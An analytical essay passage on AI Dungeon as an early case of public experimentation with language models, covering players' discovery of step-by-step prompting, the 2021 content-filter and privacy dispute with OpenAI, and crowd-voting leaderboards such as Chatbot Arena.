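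Hua and Raley also imagine using "remember" to commit Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics to memory. The laws would then be in every context, but they would only make some continuations more likely, not rule any out. They might even encourage a plot in which a robot gets around them, since many of Asimov's stories have that plot.

### Mitchell's contrary reading

Alex Mitchell, who leads a research group on narrative and play at the National University of Singapore, sees AI Dungeon's editing tools as an obstacle to critical thought. His paper *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* (2022) starts from the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky's idea of defamiliarization, that art makes familiar things strange so that people perceive them slowly and afresh. Mitchell argues that the undo, retry and edit buttons work against this, because a player who meets a strange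 sentence can just replace it, while a reader of a book has to rethink what is going on.

Mitchell prefers Project December, a work by Jason Rohrer that used the same models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. For five dollars, a visitor could log in to an imitation old computer terminal as "Professor Pedersen" and talk to "personality matrices" supposedly built by a company called Rhinehold Data Systems. Visitors chose how many credits to spend on a matrix before the conversation began and couldn't add more later. As the credits ran out, the text became corrupted and the matrix "died". After a discussion with users on Reddit, Rohrer added a "kill" command that ended a conversation early, recovered the unused credits and gave the matrix a last word. Mitchell thinks that this loss of control, together with the fiction and the lack of instructions, leads people to reflect on the technology.

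He bases this on his own close reading of the two works and a few posts by users, and did not study how players responded. He describes persuasively what the editing tools allow, but he doesn't establish whether players actually stop thinking when they press "undo".

Hua and Raley could answer that they noticed the game's assumption of a human male player in their own playthrough because they kept trying to correct it. Someone who changes a line has to decide what is wrong with it. Retrying also shows that a language model can continue the same context in many different ways. A matrix's death, by contrast, comes from Rohrer's credit system and has little to do with how GPT-3 works. Project December may also encourage attachment more than criticism. Mitchell himself notes that it can create an emotional connection with the matrices, and mentions a user who made one based on his late fiancée.

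Mitchell could fairly reply that Hua and Raley were already looking for problems when they started playing. Researchers could test the disagreement by giving some players AI Dungeon with the editing tools and others a version without them, then asking both groups to predict how the model would respond to a new prompt.

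## What players did, before and after publication

### The forums and the contributor studio

Hua and Raley's evidence about ordinary players comes from their online posts, mostly on the Reddit forum r/aidungeon. Players started the forum the day after the game's release, without Walton's knowledge, and it had 31,000 members when Hua and Raley were writing. In May 2020 it was about as large as the Reddit forum for Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate.

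Members of the AI Dungeon forum kept a list of frequently asked questions pinned to the top. Hua and Raley searched the forum for variants of "how does x work" and found many questions about the game's mechanics, along with answers from other players. People also discussed the game on r/learnmachinelearning, a forum for students of the field. Hua and Raley conclude that the community was systematically working together to understand the quirks of the game and its language model.

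Some players on the forum wanted to know how the program worked, and others tried to tell them, but someone would have to check the answers against the code or by repeated trials to know whether they were right. The forum is also weak evidence about other players, because its 31,000 members were at most about 3% of the million or more people who had tried the game. Hua and Raley note that most posts were screenshots in which players tried to outdo each other's weirdness, so the forum was at least as selective a sample of the model's writing as OpenAI's unicorn story.

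A note in the article gives better evidence of technical work. Programmers had copied the game's public code 446 times, and the two most popular unofficial versions had features of their own. Copying the code takes one click, but adding a feature requires some understanding of how the program handles the model's input and output.

Latitude also asked players directly to help with labelling in its "contributor studio". The labels helped the program recognise quests that arose mid-story, keep track of minor characters and make the game's physics a little more consistent. Hua and Raley admit that this resembles the bargain behind social media, "free use in exchange for labor and data", but they still think the studio is a strong argument for continuing in the spirit of the hackathon rather than the closed laboratory.

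That conclusion is hard to accept. Anyone could copy the code that Walton released in December 2019, but Latitude's later version was proprietary. Players who labelled data for it were improving the company's product on terms the company could change.

### Step-by-step arithmetic in July 2020

Latitude had early access to GPT-3, and Publishers Weekly reported that the company began testing it with players. Subscribers could choose it under the name "Dragon". This happened several months before Hua and Raley's article came out and is the best evidence for their argument, but they don't mention it.

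GPT-3 got most multiplication problems wrong when people simply asked for the answer. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI whose experiments Hua and Raley cite, reports in *NN Inner Monologue* that AI Dungeon players and early users of OpenAI's own service got better results in July 2020. They wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time, and the model could then reach the right answer. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists some of the original posts, several of them from the video games board of the anonymous forum 4chan. One player put the questions to "the Wise Wolf Holo", and another used a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*.

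Multiplying 23 × 47 shows why this might help. A model that answers at once has to produce 1,081 with no intermediate steps. If the character first says that 23 × 40 is 920 and 23 × 7 is 161, both numbers are in the context when the model writes the total, so it only has to add them.

Gwern offers a simple model of the gain. If a problem takes n steps and the language model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

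P(correct answer) = pⁿ

With five steps, a model that is 90% reliable at each step gets the whole problem right 59% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable does so 95% of the time. The formula explains why a small improvement at each step matters so much, but not why writing the steps down would make each one more reliable. Gwern guesses that GPT-3 had no working memory between words except the text it had already written. People rarely spell out every step in the text GPT-3 was trained on, so it rarely did so unless prompted to.

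Researchers now call the technique chain of thought, after *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published in January 2022, 18 months after the players' posts. Instead of fictional characters, Wei and colleagues used eight worked examples with the reasoning written out, which they put in the context before a new question. Small models gained little or nothing from this. In the final version of the paper, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 57% of a standard set of school mathematics problems, up from 18% with examples that gave only the answers.

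The players had no figures like these. Their posts show that GPT-3 could solve some problems this way, but not how often it did. AI Dungeon also let players regenerate a bad answer. If a method works 20% of the time, someone who tries it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one correct answer to post.

One AI Dungeon user kept better records that month while getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. The user split the job between two sessions, one to read off the next number and the other to keep a running total, and published the transcripts, marking where they had regenerated an answer. They had to regenerate two answers in the full run, and GPT-3 struggled with larger sums. A reader who pasted in the opening question got a useless reply and asked what they were doing wrong. The user answered that you had to respond to the model's mistakes and teach it. But a player who teaches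 the model may be supplying part of the solution, and a fixed test like Wei and colleagues' removes this doubt.

How much credit the players deserve depends on whether the question is who was first or who influenced later work. The headline of Reisner's April 2026 article in *The Atlantic*, "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning", is too strong as a claim about the general idea. Gwern's directory includes a 2017 paper in which Wang Ling and colleagues trained a model to solve algebra problems by generating a written rationale. The players found, apparently before any academic paper did, that GPT-3 could work through a problem without further training if the context led it to.

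The evidence that the players influenced AI laboratories is weaker. In a later online debate about what had sped up AI progress, one participant wrote that the idea of having a model write out its steps had stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for a few years, and that laboratories began training models to do this once the idea became public. Another replied that anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would try it, that people in the laboratories had discussed it many times, and that it caught on when models became good enough to benefit. The first participant cited several sources for the AI Dungeon story, but they are better evidence that the players came first than that any laboratory learned from them. Two papers from late 2021, one by Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI and one by Nye and colleagues, had also used written-out solutions before Wei and colleagues did. Gwern writes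 that academic groups "rediscovered" the technique, which is compatible with their having found it independently.

If they did, players found something important that OpenAI's published tests of GPT-3 had missed, which supports one half of the case for citizen NLP. The episode counts against the other half, because no one was responsible for collecting what players found, testing it properly and telling researchers, so it may have made little difference to the field.

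The discovery also strengthens Hua and Raley's criticism of benchmarks. Gwern argues in *GPT-3* that a successful answer can prove that a model has some knowledge, while a failure may only mean that the prompt was bad. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts raised its score above 70%. A benchmark score therefore partly measures the prompt. People who try thousands of odd prompts for fun are well placed to notice this. Mitchell thinks AI Dungeon lets players interact with the model uncritically, but the players who taught the model to multiply are exceptions.

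### GPT-3 and the 2021 filter dispute

Anyone could download GPT-2, but people could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service, which ran on computers OpenAI controlled. Hua and Raley noted that OpenAI had announced GPT-3 without releasing it to the public. They also noted that it could take on new tasks without fine-tuning, which they felt confirmed their interest in AI Dungeon's commands. They were right that steering through the context would become the usual way to direct a model. They said much less about what OpenAI could do now that every line a GPT-3 player typed passed through its service. Earlier in the article, they had written that the "remember" command validated OpenAI's "indeed-open model of research".

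OpenAI's control became obvious in the spring of 2021. Latitude recalls in *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned early that year that some players were publishing stories with sexual content involving minors, and that it told OpenAI, then its only supplier of language models. OpenAI changed its content policy to forbid such material, and Latitude agreed with the rule. According to Latitude, it could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked sex between adults and the violence common in fantasy adventures. It built its own and launched it in a hurry because it believed OpenAI might otherwise cut the game off.

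Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* gives a slightly different account, in which OpenAI's team raised the concerns and Latitude then acted. Latitude has an interest in sharing the blame, and most of the detail about deadlines and threats comes from Latitude alone. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed his company's position at the time, telling *Wired* that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one".

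Latitude switched on the filter on 26 April 2021 without telling players, who began to see a message that the AI didn't know what to say. The filter made some ridiculous mistakes, such as flagging a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player whose story was flagged because a ballerina swore after twisting an ankle. In another story, the same player could not get a mother to hug her children goodbye before work. Players also posted examples of text that the filter should have caught but didn't.

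The mistakes mattered more because employees could read the stories. Latitude explained that if a flag looked correct, its staff might look through the player's other stories, including private ones. Walton told Vice that this happened in "very few cases". Latitude later wrote that it had to review stories by hand to comply with OpenAI's policy. It also admitted that an automatic system had banned some players by mistake.

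A security flaw made players' fears about privacy worse. According to Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability*, an outsider got into the game's systems between 15 and 19 April. The outsider, a security researcher, estimated in a published report that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit and almost half were unsuitable for work. These rough estimates suggest that a large share of players were using the game for private fantasy. These players may have learned something about language models along the way, but it is a stretch to call this "the real work" of evaluation, as Hua and Raley did.

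Many players objected less to the rule than to the secrecy, the errors and the reading of private text. They posted so much on the game's unofficial Discord server that its moderators temporarily closed it to get some sleep. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. Some players moved to NovelAI, a new service built on GPT-Neo, a model whose weights anyone could download. A reporter for Utah Business watched NovelAI's Discord server grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the service's first test version was ready.

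Players also did something much closer to what Hua and Raley had in mind when they discovered unsafe material in the text Latitude had used for fine-tuning, as the company acknowledges. In response, Latitude removed the material and trained a new model. It then found that OpenAI had also trained its original model on unsafe data. The game could therefore produce forbidden content without the player asking for it, and Latitude concedes that it banned some people for text they hadn't written. The players' investigation had exposed a failure that the companies' own checks had missed. Latitude could replace its own data, but neither it nor the players could correct OpenAI's.

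Players then learned that their stories had been shared outside Latitude. On 27 May 2021 Latitude found out that about 100 extracts from AI Dungeon stories had appeared on 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a worker at a subcontractor of OpenAI's data-labelling supplier, who was supposed to label text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. Latitude writes that OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. It blames its own lawyers for part of the delay in telling players, and says OpenAI had to approve its public statements at the time. Hua and Raley's worry about free use in exchange for data had come true, though in a form they hadn't described, because players did not know their stories were being used this way.

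In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading players' private stories and reached a new agreement with OpenAI. According to Techdirt, a request that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to one of Latitude's own models instead of stopping the game, although players then got slower responses. Latitude later made other companies its main suppliers and changed its system so it didn't depend on any single supplier.

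The players won these changes by complaining and by leaving. They could leave because there was another model with public weights, though it was weaker than GPT-3. This supports Hua and Raley's view that the public needs models it can work on directly. The episode also shows that players have little influence through play alone when one company runs the model and another owns the game.

### AI Dungeon and crowd voting today

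AI Dungeon is still running. In *How does content moderation work?*, Latitude promises never to moderate unpublished single-player stories or ban anyone for them. Instead, it limits what the model will write, which at least places the responsibility with Latitude, since it chose the model.

Latitude's newer product is Voyage, a platform for making and playing role-playing games, which it opened to the public in August 2026. In a press release that April, Latitude said that a deterministic "World Engine" keeps track of health, possessions, places and relationships over thousands of turns, so that the language model can't lose or invent them. Ordinary code now decides whether the hero has a sword, which in the 2019 game existed only as a word in the context. The engine is proprietary, but a critic who could read its code would learn much more about the game than Hua and Raley expected to learn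 from AI Dungeon's.

AI Dungeon had reached a million players by early 2020. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. The first figure counts everyone who had ever played and the second counts people active in a given week, but the difference in scale is clear. OpenAI's users also have models that work through problems in steps without a prompt involving a fictional wolf. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that companies' specially trained "reasoning" models were still new in 2024. By May 2026, one from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt.

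Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023, comes closest to organising ordinary users' judgements on a large scale. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, which one can read as predictions about future votes. On the scale it uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

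P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a model's rating. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time. Chiang and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), reported more than 240,000 votes and found that experts agreed with the crowd's choices in 72% to 83% of the cases they checked.

This resolves two of the difficulties with AI Dungeon. Both models answer the same question, so the judgements are comparable, and somebody collects them. It also requires no reference text. However, companies have strong reasons to do well on a public leaderboard. Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of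 all the data from the site, while 83 models with public weights together received less than a third.

Publishing only the best result raises a rating even if all the versions are equally good. If chance moves the measured rating of each of 27 such versions up or down by a typical 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 when it picked the unicorn story from ten attempts, but it disclosed the number. The site's operators disputed parts of the criticism and replied that one company's choice to submit more models doesn't mean that others are treated unfairly.

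A vote also contains less information than a complaint on a forum. It records which answer someone preferred, but not whether the reason was accuracy, length, a friendly tone or something else. The AI Dungeon players who found unsafe text in the fine-tuning data told Latitude what was wrong and where to look. Latitude could not have learned this from any number of votes for a rival model.
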